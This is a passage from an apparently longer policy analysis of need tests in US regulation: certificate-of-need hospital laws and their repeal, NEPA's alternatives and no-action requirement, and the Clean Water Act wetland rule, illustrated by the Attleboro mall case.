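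If the total number of operations stayed the same, the average programme performed about a third fewer. Supporters of CON laws expect this to harm patients because surgical teams get less practice. Cutler and colleagues found that operations shifted away from high-volume hospitals but towards high-volume surgeons. Patients also moved from surgeons of standard quality to better ones, and the distance they travelled for surgery fell by about 9%. The new programmes seem to have given the best surgeons more opportunities to operate. It is unclear whether these gains justified the cost of 21 extra programmes, since the state got more places to have an operation but no more operations.

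Findings on deaths vary with the method used. An early study compared Pennsylvania, which had repealed its law, with New Jersey, which had kept its own, and found no change in bypass deaths over three years. Later studies found that deaths fell after repeal. In one multistate study, the improvement was statistically significant for about five years. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the estimated benefit did not shrink much after that but became less certain.

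A 2002 comparison of states with and without CON laws had found the opposite, with more bypass deaths in states without them. In *Certificate of need laws*, Conover and Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 articles and concluded that, on average, the laws reduce deaths from heart surgery but raise deaths among older people overall. On heart surgery, the studies of repeals deserve more weight because they compare the same states before and after a change. In the comparison between states, those without CON laws may simply have had sicker patients. Conover and Bailey estimated that, overall, the laws' costs somewhat exceed their benefits. Liang and Lindsey give the difference as $302 million a year, or $1.08 of cost for every dollar of benefit. That is close enough to even that a small error could reverse the result.

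New Jersey kept its CON law but in 1996 relaxed it for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The number of facilities doubled. Before the reform, black and white patients had the examination at very different rates, and afterwards the gap disappeared. Two related studies from 2009 found no such trend in neighboring states, so a regional trend probably doesn't explain the result, though another change within New Jersey might. A formula that compares total capacity with total demand would not have shown this gap, just as Kentucky's formula did not show a shortage of nurses who spoke Nepali.

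### Surgery centers after repeal

Between 1991 and 2019, six states stopped requiring certificates for ambulatory surgery centers, which perform operations that don't require an overnight stay. Thomas Stratmann, Markus Bjoerkheim and Christopher Koopman studied these repeals using newer statistical methods that account for states repealing at different dates. Courtemanche and Garuccio single out the study for its rigor.

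The number of centers per person rose by 44% to 47% across states that repealed their laws, and by 92% to 112% in those states' rural areas. The increase was gradual and leveled off after about ten years. A study covering only the first two or three years after repeal would have missed much of it.

This is strong evidence that CON laws had been keeping surgery centers out, but it doesn't show that patients had more operations. Courtemanche and Garuccio found no consistent effect in the wider research on the total number of surgeries, although CON laws seem to reduce less urgent ones, such as joint replacements, more than heart or cancer surgery.

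### Florida since 2019

Florida ended its certificate-of-need requirement for general hospitals and complex services such as organ transplants in July 2019, and for specialty hospitals in July 2021. Nursing homes, hospices and ambulance services still need certificates. Reformers had reason to expect rapid growth, because the number of home health agencies had doubled in the ten years after Florida stopped requiring certificates for them in 2000.

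The number of hospitals operating in the state rose from 285 just before the reform to 301 in 2024. That is an increase of about 6% in five years, compared with 1% in the five years before. According to Mitchell and Slivinski, companies announced plans for at least 65 hospitals between 2020 and 2022, whereas the state had approved only 20 between 2016 and 2018. Those two figures measure different things, because an announced hospital may never open.

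Florida also gained nearly two million residents, so the number of hospitals per person barely changed. Beds per person fell by 0.9% in the four years before the reform and rose by 1.6% in the four years after. Surgery centers per person also barely changed. Florida already had more of them than the average state with few CON requirements, probably because it has so many retirees.

These figures have no comparison state, and the period includes the pandemic, so they can't isolate the effect of the reform. Mitchell and Slivinski suggest that supply may need longer to adjust, which would fit the ten-year rise in surgery centers elsewhere. They conclude that both supporters and opponents of CON laws expected too much from Florida's reform. The reform also ended some lawsuits, a gain that doesn't appear in the totals. Jackson Health System had won approval for a hospital near Miami before 2019,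 but rivals challenged the approval, and Jackson's chief executive said the dispute had cost millions of dollars.

### Do the laws protect hospitals that must treat everyone?

Hospitals defend CON laws mainly by arguing that, without them, surgery centers would take the profitable patients whose fees pay for emergency care, and a hospital might then have to close its maternity ward or shut altogether. Critics call this the cream-skimming argument.

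The first part of this argument is sound. In earlier research, Courtemanche and a colleague found that a hospital performs fewer outpatient operations when a surgery center opens nearby, and that the centers take the most profitable patients. Another study estimated that the hospital loses 4.3% of its outpatient surgery.

It is hard to find evidence that CON laws make hospitals more profitable, although by this reasoning they should. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculated that operating margins in 2024 averaged 5.1% in CON states and 5.9% elsewhere. Both studies of profits with causal designs found that hospitals eventually earned more after repeal. In Pennsylvania, hospitals that already offered heart surgery lost profits at first, recovered by 2002 and ended the study period as the most profitable in the state.

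If hospitals spend their extra income on patients who can't pay, their profits would not rise, but CON states should provide more charity care. Mitchell and Slivinski cite a 2014 study by Stratmann and Jacob Russ as evidence against this prediction. They also see a contradiction in the argument, because states adopted CON laws to hold down what patients and insurers pay, yet the laws can fund emergency care only if hospitals collect more from somebody. Courtemanche and Garuccio reply that a restriction that would be harmful in an ordinary market may be useful if it offsets another burden, such as the duty to treat everyone. That is possible in theory, but only if the extra money reaches the hospitals that need it.

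The evidence is too thin to settle whether repealing CON laws causes hospitals to close. Stratmann, Bjoerkheim and Koopman found no sign that repeal for surgery centers leads rural hospitals to close. Their central estimate was a fall of 0.042 closures per 100,000 residents, but the margin of error runs from a rise that would more than double closures to a fall large enough to eliminate them. Two older findings favor defenders of the laws. Rural hospitals in CON states were less likely to convert into other kinds of facility, and Ohio lost fourteen hospitals with maternity programs after repeal. The Ohio figure comes from a report by the consulting firm Ascendient, published by the Kentucky Hospital Association, and it doesn't show how many would have closed without repeal.

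A newer study of repeal in five states found substantially more hospitals afterwards, in both rural and urban areas, but the hospitals were smaller and the total number of beds fell. More hospitals may mean shorter journeys, but a rural patient who needs intensive care might prefer one larger hospital to two small ones.

Slivinski and Mitchell found a starker rural gap in their 2026 paper, which compared the most rural counties in thirteen states with below-average incomes. In these counties, states that require no certificate for a hospital averaged 21.5 hospitals per 100,000 people, and states that require one averaged 7.4. But four thinly populated states, Kansas, South Dakota, Montana and Wyoming, account for most of the gap. Without them, the only remaining states without hospital CON laws are Oklahoma and Arkansas, which average about 10. Iowa, which has a hospital CON law, has 13.6.

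Ascendient's report makes the same point about hospitals in general. States without CON laws tend to have fewer people per square mile, so they need more hospitals per person to keep one within reach. The difference between states with and without CON laws disappears when researchers count hospitals per square mile instead.

CON laws have not been enough to keep rural hospitals open. Tennessee lost 16 hospitals, 13 of them rural, between 2010 and 2024 while its law was in force, according to News From The States' *Tennessee passes legislation to reform hospital certificate of need law*. More might have closed without the law, but the closures increased the pressure to change it.

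### The position in 2026

Tennessee is phasing out much of its certificate-of-need law. Counties without a hospital have been exempt from most requirements since July 2025, according to the State of Tennessee's *Certificate of Need Exemptions* page. The Tennessee General Assembly's *SB 1369* (2026), which became law in May, ends the requirement for acute care hospitals from July 2030. Satellite emergency departments and cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart, become exempt in July 2028. Some services will still need a certificate, including nursing homes, hospices and organ transplants.

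New acute care hospitals in Tennessee will have to accept patients on the state's Medicaid programme and provide charity care, according to EconoTimes' *Tennessee’s Hospital Rule Changes Trail Its Federal Grant Pledge* (2026). These duties address cream-skimming more directly than a CON law does, because newcomers may compete for profitable patients but must also take some unprofitable ones.

The federal government once threatened to withhold money from states without CON laws. It now offers states money to loosen them, by scoring applications to its $50 billion rural health fund partly on CON policy. CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* reports that six states indicated plans to revisit their laws. The incentive looks modest, because CON policy makes up only 1.75% of the scoring formula. States have until the end of 2027 to make the changes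 they promise, after which the government will recover money paid for any they haven't made. Tennessee had promised to end its requirements for all types of facility by January 2027, well before the dates in its new law.

*Fixing NC's troubled hospital approval system* (Thomae, 2026) describes a major legal challenge to North Carolina's certificate-of-need law by Jay Singleton, an eye surgeon in New Bern. Some critics want the courts to strike the law down, and others want the legislature to repeal or amend it. The hospital lobby prefers to keep it.

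The counts of 35 and 39 CON states differ because the lower one, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, includes only formal programmes. Courtemanche and Garuccio also use a count of 38, which adds Arizona, Minnesota and Wisconsin, where other approval rules or bans on expansion have a similar effect. The count of 39 includes any state that requires a certificate for at least one service. It therefore includes New Mexico, which requires one only for ambulance services and which the National Conference treats as having no programme. Researchers who compare "CON states" with the rest also have to decide which states to include, and Liang and Lindsey put Arizona, Minnesota and Wisconsin among the states without CON laws.

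## Environmental review and the no-action alternative

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed on January 1, 1970, requires a US federal agency that plans a major project to compare it with other ways of meeting the same purpose and with not going ahead at all. While a certificate-of-need agency asks whether demand exceeds capacity, an agency carrying out a NEPA review describes how each option would affect the environment, and NEPA does not stop it from choosing the most harmful one.

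### What an agency must do

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must write a full report, called an environmental impact statement, for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". A private project can qualify if its builder needs federal land, money or permission. A solar farm on a company's own land may therefore fall outside NEPA, while an identical one on leased federal desert is covered.

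Agencies sort their actions into three levels of review. Routine actions that normally have no significant effect fall under a categorical exclusion, and the agency only has to check that nothing unusual applies. If the agency is unsure how serious the effects would be, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to write a full statement. Only about 1% of reviews involve a full statement, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises agencies on NEPA.

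The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) requires every environmental impact statement to cover five subjects: the proposal's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, a reasonable range of alternatives, the relationship between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up.

The review begins when the agency publishes a notice of intent and invites comments. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) describes how the agency then publishes a draft statement, takes comments on it, and answers them in a final statement. The agency announces its choice in a record of decision, and that choice may combine parts of several alternatives in the statement.

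### How the purpose decides which alternatives count

An alternative has to be technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. The agency states that purpose in a purpose-and-need statement before it compares alternatives. If the purpose is to carry 40,000 more commuters a day across a river, the agency might compare a bridge, a tunnel, a ferry and a railway, but if it is to build a six-lane bridge at a particular street, only the bridge qualifies.

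*Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991) shows how much an agency's definition of a project's purpose can narrow the alternatives it studies. Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline with a hub in Fort Wayne, Indiana, wanted to move to Toledo, Ohio. Toledo's port authority needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to expand its airport. The FAA defined the project's purpose as helping Toledo launch a new cargo hub. No airport outside Toledo could do that, so the FAA studied only two options in detail, approving the expansion or taking no action.

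Neighbors of the airport sued, but a divided federal appeals court upheld the FAA's choice of alternatives in an opinion by then-Judge Clarence Thomas. The court said that an agency may not define its goals so narrowly that only one option could meet them, but should take the applicant's aims into account.

Another appeals court was stricter in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The Corps had approved a dam and reservoir to supply the city of Marion, Illinois, and a nearby water district, assuming that the two should share a single source. The court rejected the environmental review because the Corps had never examined whether separate sources would work.

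A broad statement of purpose leaves too many alternatives to study. Bennon and Wilson point out that planners could study an unlimited number of alternatives for any infrastructure project, so someone has to limit the list. The applicant's own aims are a natural basis for that limit, since a cargo airline has no use for an approved railway. But the public may care more about moving cargo than about which city gets the hub.

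Agencies must consider the no-action alternative even when the purpose statement is very narrow, because NEPA mentions it by name. But an official who treats the purpose as settled will regard no action as a failure. If the purpose is to give Toledo a cargo hub, for example, the official will reject leaving the airport as it is, however little the hub is worth. A true need test would make the applicant prove the need, which the agency in a NEPA review usually just states in the first pages.

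### Two meanings of no action

For a new project, no action means that nobody builds it. For land that an agency already manages, it means "continuing with the present course of action until that action is changed", according to the council's guidance, quoted in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* (Ruple and Capone, 2016).

The meaning chosen for "no action" can determine whether a plan appears to increase or reduce an effect. Suppose the current plan for a stretch of federal land allows 100 oil wells and a new plan would allow 80. The new plan removes 20 wells compared with present management, but adds 80 compared with empty land. Ruple and Capone used present management as their baseline when they studied 16 land plans in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming. On average, the old plans allowed off-road driving on 616,202 acres and the new ones on 205,709, a fall of 67%. Measured against untouched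 land, the same new plans would have shown an average increase of 205,709 acres.

The council's 1981 guidance, *Forty Most Asked Questions*, also told agencies to include in the no-action alternative what other people would predictably do if the agency refused permission. In its example, if refusing a railway to a facility would lead someone to build a road and send trucks instead, the agency should analyze the truck traffic. This is rival replacement, which would matter just as much to a no-action baseline for an AI model.

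Congress wrote part of this into the act in 2023. When agencies compare alternatives, they must now analyze "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action". Suppose a proposed wind farm would do 2 units of harm to birds and habitat. If a gas plant would otherwise supply the same power and do 5 units of harm, refusing the wind farm adds 3 units of harm. If another wind farm would be built on a less sensitive site and do only 1 unit of harm, refusal avoids 1 unit. The analysis therefore depends on a forecast of what others would do, and the applicant has an incentive to predict the gas plant.

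The amendment covers only environmental harm. Higher electricity prices or lost jobs may well influence the agency's decision, but this clause doesn't require the agency to analyze them as harms of not acting.

### Why the test is procedural

Section 101 of the act sets out broad aims, such as "productive harmony" between people and nature, and section 102 sets out the procedure. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided to enforce the procedure strictly but leave agencies wide discretion over the aims. According to Behimer and Courchesne, in *NEPA Without CEQ*, no one has ever used NEPA to overturn the substance of an agency's decision. An agency may find that the no-action alternative would be best for the environment and still approve the project, unless another law requires it to refuse.

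Courts can stop a project until the agency fixes its environmental analysis. In 1971 a federal court halted work on the Gillham Dam in Arkansas because the Army Corps of Engineers had not examined the alternatives well enough. Opponents learned that they could use the threat of delay to bargain.

The Century Freeway in Los Angeles is an extreme example. A court stopped it in 1972, when the state had already cleared a third of the route. The state settled in 1979 and agreed, among other things, to build housing that it expected to cost $300 million. The freeway opened in 1993 at a cost of about $2.2 billion, up from an original budget of $500 million. Inflation must explain part of the increase, and the opponents had sued under California's environmental law as well as NEPA. In Boston, highway planners trying to keep the Big Dig out of court signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset its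 effects. According to the account that Bennon and Wilson cite, those agreements made up half of the project's cost.

A procedural test can change projects a great deal, but how it changes them depends partly on who has the money and motive to sue. In Kentucky's certificate-of-need hearings, the objectors were would-be competitors. In NEPA cases they are usually environmental groups, which filed 70% of the trial-court cases in one study covering 2001 to 2015. Those groups have less to gain commercially from blocking a project, but they also have no particular reason to care about the people who would have used it.

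### The Uinta Basin railway

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made it much harder to win such a suit. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin with the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. It did not fully analyze the extra drilling the railway might cause in the basin or the pollution from refining the oil elsewhere. The Board reasoned that it had no authority over wells or refineries, that future drilling was speculative and that it couldn't tell which refineries would take the oil.

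Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups challenged the approval, and the appeals court in Washington agreed that the statement was inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025. It held that judges must give agencies substantial deference on how much to study, as long as their choices fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness". It also held that NEPA does not require an agency to evaluate the effects of a separate project, such as a future oil field or a distant refinery. Three of the eight justices who took part agreed only with the result. In their view, the Board could not lawfully have refused the railway over harm that other people's use of the oil might cause.

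Behimer and Courchesne argue that the Court misread its own precedent. In an earlier case, the Court had told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", such as how nuclear waste will behave over a very long time. The Court extended this deference to much more ordinary judgments. They also find the decision hard to reconcile with the Court's recent rulings that judges should defer less to agencies on the meaning of statutes. This second criticism is weaker, because deciding how much detail to put in a report is different from deciding what a law means.

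The ruling also affects the comparison with the no-action alternative. Suppose the railway would bring 8 units of benefit, mostly from selling the oil. Building and running it would do 2 units of harm, and the extra drilling and refining would do another 10. If the agency counts only the railway's own harm, going ahead is 6 units better than no action. If it counts all the harm, going ahead is 4 units worse. An agency that includes the oil money but leaves out the oil's pollution counts benefits more broadly than harms, and after *Seven County* a court will seldom object.

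Judges will probably also defer more to agencies on which alternatives are feasible, since the Court included that among the judgments it wants left to them. Courts may therefore limit narrow purpose statements less than they once did, although *Seven County* did not concern one.

### The rules that went and the duties that stayed

From 1978 until 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations governed how every federal agency carried out NEPA. They rested on an order by President Carter, because the act gives the council an advisory role. In 2024 a panel of the appeals court in Washington concluded that the council had never had the power to issue binding rules. President Trump revoked Carter's order on January 20, 2025, and the council withdrew the regulations effective April 11. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made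 the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026. The council had received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and none changed its conclusion.

The act itself still requires agencies to write a statement for any major action with significant effects, cover the five subjects, use reliable data, and study feasible alternatives, including no action. Since the 2023 amendments, they must also keep to page limits and normally finish a statement within two years, and a project's sponsor can sue if they miss the deadline. Each agency must adopt its own procedures in consultation with the council.

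In February 2026 the Department of the Interior confirmed that it would keep most of its environmental review procedures in a handbook outside the Code of Federal Regulations, so that it can revise them faster. It also kept rules that let applicants and their contractors prepare the environmental documents. An applicant may therefore write the first version of the case against its own project, although the agency remains responsible for what the documents say.

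The most important loss may be the requirement in the council's regulations that agencies publish a draft statement for public comment. The act requires agencies to invite comments when they announce that they will write a statement, but at that stage the public has no analysis to criticize. An agency can still publish a draft, and its own procedures may require it to, but no government-wide regulation now requires one.

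### How long the reviews take

Two figures often quoted for the length of a review are not comparable, so they don't show that agencies halved the time. The 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024 is a median that stops at the final statement, while the 4.5 years for statements from 2010 to 2018 is a mean that runs to the record of decision. The Council on Environmental Quality also gives comparable figures, all in years from the notice of intent.

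| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to final statement | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Median time to decision | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean time to decision | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Measured the same way, the median time to a final statement fell from 3.2 years to 2.2 in 2024, or by just under a third. The mean fell by less. A few very slow reviews raise the mean. If five reviews take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 years, for example, the median is 2 and the mean is 4. Of the 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, 542 took two years or less, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The median is the better guide to a typical project, though an investor worried about a very slow review may care more about the mean.

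The council published these figures a week before the Biden administration ended and credited recent reforms with part of the improvement. The figures are too early to support that claim, because the two-year deadline was less than two years old and many of the statements finished in 2024 had begun before it existed. The data also group statements by the year agencies finished them, so they leave out reviews that began in 2022 and are still going, as well as reviews that agencies cancelled.

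The reported review times also include periods when nobody was working on the review. A sponsor may run out of money or change the design, or Congress may hold up the funds, and agencies have not consistently recorded such pauses. The figures therefore overstate how much time the reviews themselves needed.

Environmental impact statements have become much longer. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423, most under 15 pages. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices, even though the council's regulations recommended no more than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Between 2003 and 2012, the Department of Energy paid an average of $5.8 million per statement and $110,000 per environmental assessment.

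### Two readings of the lawsuits

Bennon and Wilson searched legal databases for lawsuits against 355 large energy and transport projects with final impact statements from 2010 to 2018. They found suits against 100 projects, or 28%. In 89 of those cases, the opponents claimed a violation of NEPA.

Defenders of the act usually cite much lower figures. Ruple and Race estimated that opponents challenged only about 0.22% of NEPA decisions in court, or roughly 1 in 450. This is compatible with Bennon and Wilson's 28% because it includes categorical exclusions, which make up the great majority of decisions and mostly concern minor actions. Ruple and Race also estimated that 16% of final statements led to a court ruling on whether they were adequate. Bennon and Wilson's figure is higher partly because they looked only at large infrastructure and also counted suits that ended without a ruling. Their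 figure is more useful to someone planning a pipeline or a railway, while 0.22% is a fairer measure of NEPA's burden on the government as a whole, although a new highway and a minor repair count equally in it.

The rate varies widely between sectors.

| Sector | Projects | Average review, years | Share with a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 | 64% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 | 38% |
| Power lines | 42 | 3.8 | 31% |
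| Light rail | 16 | 5.1 | 50% |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 7.1 | 20% |
| New highways | 31 | 9.6 | 26% |

Solar farms and light rail, which many environmentalists want more of, were taken to court more often than highways. Bennon and Wilson suggest this is because people sue over local effects. A neighbor who objects to losing a stretch of desert can sue over whether the agency studied the desert properly, and the court will not weigh that loss against the project's climate benefits. Some of the sectors are small, though, and only solar had a statistically significant link with lawsuits.

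With light rail as the main exception, sectors with short reviews tend to have more lawsuits. Critics and defenders explain this in different ways.

Critics blame the delay on fear of lawsuits. Judges have generally deferred to agencies on subjects they studied but not on those they left out, so agencies protect themselves by studying everything anybody mentions, a habit known as litigation-proofing. Highway departments spend public money and can wait, but solar developers have their own capital at risk, so they accept a quicker review and a greater chance of being sued. If the critics are right, the 28% understates the effect of litigation, because it leaves out the years agencies spend avoiding suits that nobody files. Bennon and Wilson would keep judicial review but have Congress clearly define what agencies may decide for themselves.

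Defenders think careful work prevents lawsuits. Ruple and Race found that agencies with longer reviews faced proportionally fewer challenges, and they warn that strict deadlines could produce worse statements and more suits. Ruple and Capone's study of land plans lends this some support. Three of the 16 plans needed a supplement to fix defects in the draft. Agencies wrote those three drafts in an average of 977 days, compared with 1,420 for the others, but the three plans then took about a year longer to finish. Three plans are too few to prove much, and they may simply have been the most disputed ones.

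Both explanations could be true, since an agency may write better statements because it fears a lawsuit. A change in the risk of being sued that was unrelated to the quality of the work would separate them, and *Seven County* comes close to such a change. If agencies had mainly been protecting themselves, the statements they begin after May 2025 should be shorter and take less time to finish, without attracting more successful challenges. But the new deadlines and the removal of the regulations came at nearly the same time as the ruling, so researchers will struggle to separate the effects of the three.

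Defenders can also point out that much of the delay comes after the review is over. By late 2022, at least four years after their final statements, fewer than half of the 355 projects Bennon and Wilson studied were complete. Another 24% were under construction and 16% were still in planning. Lawsuits account for some of this delay, but so do engineering, budgets and elections.

Agencies completed 1,776 impact statements in 1976 and 577 in 1984, and more recently between 120 and 167 a year. Some sponsors may have given up on projects that deserved to go ahead, which would be a drawback of NEPA. Others may have redesigned their projects to do less damage and so avoid a full statement, which would be a benefit. Neither side can tell from the data how often each happened, because no statement is completed in either case.

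### Do the reviews reduce harm?

The most direct evidence comes from *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (Ruple and Capone, 2016), which examines impact statements for large oil and gas developments in the same four western states, dating from January 2004 to October 2014. It compares the project each company first proposed with the one the agency finally approved. The approved projects did substantially less damage. For example, their emissions of fine dust and nitrogen oxides were at least 23% lower. Most of the reduction came between the draft and the final statement, when agencies had to take public comments.

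They also found that statements with more alternatives led to larger reductions. This is the best sign that an alternatives analysis does some good even when an agency is free to ignore it. An official with four layouts can combine the well sites from one with the road from another.

The sample covers one industry in one region, so the result may not hold for highways or ports. The number of alternatives also was not assigned at random. Large, disputed projects are likely to get more alternatives, and they also have more that an agency can cut. Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, require some of the same reductions. Ruple and Capone accept that those laws explain part of the result but think they cannot explain all of it.

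A company that expects cuts can also propose more than it wants. If it wants 100 wells, proposes 150 and settles for 100, the study records a one-third reduction even though the review changed nothing. A more convincing baseline would be what companies build on nearby private land, where NEPA often doesn't apply.

Their later study of the 16 land plans avoids this problem because it compares the plans with the management already in force, not with a company's request. The plans closed 43% more land to oil and gas leasing, yet the number of wells planners expected rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. Ruple and Capone suggest that companies already held leases on the best land and could reach more of the oil by drilling sideways. The reviews may have protected land without giving up much drilling, or they may have mostly protected land nobody wanted to drill.

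The study tested 14 measures without adjusting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 0.7 significant results on average, and the study found four. Three of those four describe the same shift of land from looser to stricter leasing terms, so they are not independent of one another. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that often sues under NEPA, helped fund the research but had no part in its design or analysis. Ruple and Capone call the results preliminary.

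### How often agencies choose no action

Neither of the large datasets records how often an agency reviewed a project and then chose no action. Bennon and Wilson report that 14% of their projects were later cancelled, and that projects with lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled. But a sponsor can cancel an approved project because prices fell or funding ran out. In the council's data, 1,768 of the 1,903 final statements had a signed decision by November 2024. Some of the other 135 were recent and still awaiting a decision, and a signed decision may choose no action.

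Even a full count of no-action decisions would be hard to interpret, because a sponsor who sees that the agency is leaning towards no action can withdraw before the decision, just as applicants for certificates of need withdraw when a competitor objects. A low count could mean that agencies approve nearly everything, or that sponsors usually withdraw hopeless projects before a decision is made.

Agencies sometimes choose no action. A state development authority in Alaska wants to build the Ambler Road, a 211-mile industrial road that would cross federal land to reach a remote mining district. The Bureau of Land Management approved it in 2020. Opponents sued, the bureau reviewed the road again, and in June 2024 it chose no action because of the expected harm to caribou and to Alaska Native communities that live by hunting and fishing. In October 2025 President Trump reversed that choice and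 told agencies to issue the permits. The bureau had new evidence when it reversed its approval in 2024, but the 2025 reversal came after a change of president, without a new impact statement.

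## Permits refused when a substitute exists: wetlands and ozone-depleting chemicals

Under NEPA, an agency can find a less harmful alternative and still approve the original project. By contrast, Section 404 of the US Clean Water Act bars officials from letting a developer fill a wetland if there is a practicable and less damaging way to carry out the project. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, exempts a use from its bans only if no feasible substitute exists. Both tests limit what can be approved, so decisions depend heavily on what counts as a substitute.

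### The rule for wetlands

Anyone who wants to put rock, sand or soil into waters that the Clean Water Act covers needs a permit, normally from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps must follow guidelines that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) developed with the Army. *Restrictions on discharge*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the central rule. Officials may not permit a discharge if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem, unless that alternative would cause other significant environmental damage.

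Suppose a developer is considering three sites for a shopping mall. Building on site A would mean filling 30 acres of wetland, and building on site B would mean filling 10. Site C has no wetland, but building there would cost more than anyone could afford. The Corps rules out C as impracticable and can permit only B, even if the developer applied for A.

An alternative is practicable if it is available and feasible, given cost, existing technology and logistics "in light of overall project purposes". A site the applicant doesn't own can count if the applicant could reasonably obtain it.

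The guidelines are stricter for projects that don't need to be in a wetland, such as malls, than for those that do, such as marinas. For a mall, officials presume that practicable sites outside wetlands exist and that building on them would do less harm, and the applicant must clearly demonstrate otherwise. *Bersani v. EPA*, a 1990 comment in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, explains why the burden falls on the applicant. The Corps lacks the resources to search for sites on behalf of every developer, and it knows less than they do about their options. Wetlands also tend to be cheaper than dry land, so developers have little reason to look elsewhere unless the law requires it.

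Even if an applicant has no practicable alternative, the Corps must refuse a discharge that would significantly degrade the waters, violate state water-quality standards or jeopardize an endangered species. The guidelines therefore combine a safety test with a limited need test. A developer must show that a mall can't practicably be built without filling the wetland, but doesn't have to show that the area needs another mall.

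### How cost and purpose decide the outcome

Almost every alternative would reduce the developer's profit, because developers normally apply for the most profitable site. If any substantial loss of profit makes an alternative impracticable, the Corps will hardly ever find a practicable one. The Columbia comment argues that the Corps reads the rule this way. In a New Jersey case, a company wanted to build offices, warehouses and shops on a wetland. The Corps rejected three alternatives because of their effect on the project's finances: splitting the project between several dry sites, moving it to a place with poorer highway access, and making it smaller.

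Suppose a developer expects a profit of $10 million from a wetland site and $8 million from a dry one, and filling the wetland would destroy $3 million worth of flood protection and wildlife habitat. An official who considers only the developer's $2 million loss may call the dry site impracticable and grant the permit. An official who compares that loss with the damage will refuse, because the public would lose $3 million to save the developer $2 million. The Columbia comment considers the second approach a plausible reading of the guidelines and the first indefensible. The second approach requires putting a dollar value on the damage, and the comment proposes making applicants accept a reasonable upper estimate.

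Courts have usually accepted the Corps' judgment on cost. In a case described by the law firm Perkins Coie, a federal appeals court upheld a permit for a town center. The Corps had agreed, based on several market studies the applicant submitted, that a smaller project would be uneconomic.

Defining a project's purpose narrowly can rule out alternatives just as effectively. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, the Corps described one applicant's purpose as providing two homes and a tennis court. It concluded that no alternative existed after an estate agent wrote in a letter that the only other prime land in the area was too small and too expensive. A court later invalidated the permit.

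The most recent major ruling gives applicants more room to define their purpose. Denver's water utility predicted in 2002 that demand would exceed supply by 2016, and proposed raising a dam northwest of Boulder by 131 feet. It also wanted to depend less on its southern network, which serves 90% of its customers and has no connection to the northern one. The Corps took from 2003 to 2017 to grant the permit. Environmental groups sued. A trial court held that the Corps had defined the purpose too narrowly, and it barred the utility from filling the enlarged reservoir. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit reversed that decision in *Save the Colorado v. Graham*, holding that the Corps may include several related purposes in its definition.

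Each added purpose shortens the list of alternatives. A new reservoir on the southern network could qualify if the only aim is more water, but not if the project must also strengthen the northern network. By the time of the ruling, the utility had finished the dam, at a cost of about $600 million.

### The Attleboro mall

Sweedens Swamp is a red maple swamp of about 50 acres in South Attleboro, Massachusetts. The Second Circuit's *Bersani v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), also known as *Bersani v. Robichaud*, describes how the developer Pyramid tried to build a shopping mall there. Pyramid bought the swamp in December 1983 from DeBartolo, the company that had begun the project. In August 1984, Pyramid asked the Corps for permission to fill or alter 32 acres.

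There was a dry site in nearby North Attleboro, but on July 1, 1983, a rival, New England Development, had bought options to purchase it. Pyramid told officials the site was unsuitable because it had too little traffic and poor road access, department stores doubted it would work, and local people had resisted earlier plans. A consultant for the Corps found that a mall was feasible on either site, though the area could support only one.

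The Corps' New England office recommended refusal, but its national headquarters overruled it. General John Wall, the director of civil works, accepted Pyramid's offer to create 36 acres of new wetland in a gravel pit, reasoning that with this addition, building on either site would do about the same harm. Wall also thought the North Attleboro site was unavailable because another developer held options on it.

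The EPA vetoed the permit in May 1986. It doubted that the artificial wetland would succeed. It also held that the alternative site had to be judged by whether it was available when Pyramid entered the market, meaning when Pyramid began looking for a site. The EPA dated this to the spring of 1983, before the rival bought options on the alternative site, while Pyramid dated it to that September, after the purchase.

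Two of the three appeal judges upheld the veto. They reasoned that the rule exists to make developers look for dry land, and that developers need this incentive while they are choosing a site. If officials considered only the sites available at the time of the application, a developer could buy a wetland, wait for the alternatives to disappear and then apply. The market-entry rule also protects developers if a better site comes up for sale after they have committed to one.

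The exact date mattered less than the dispute over it suggests, because Pyramid could have tried to buy the options from its rival even in September. The judges found no evidence that it had asked. When the EPA requested more information about the site's availability, Pyramid replied that none existed. Pyramid had the burden of proof, so the missing evidence counted against it.

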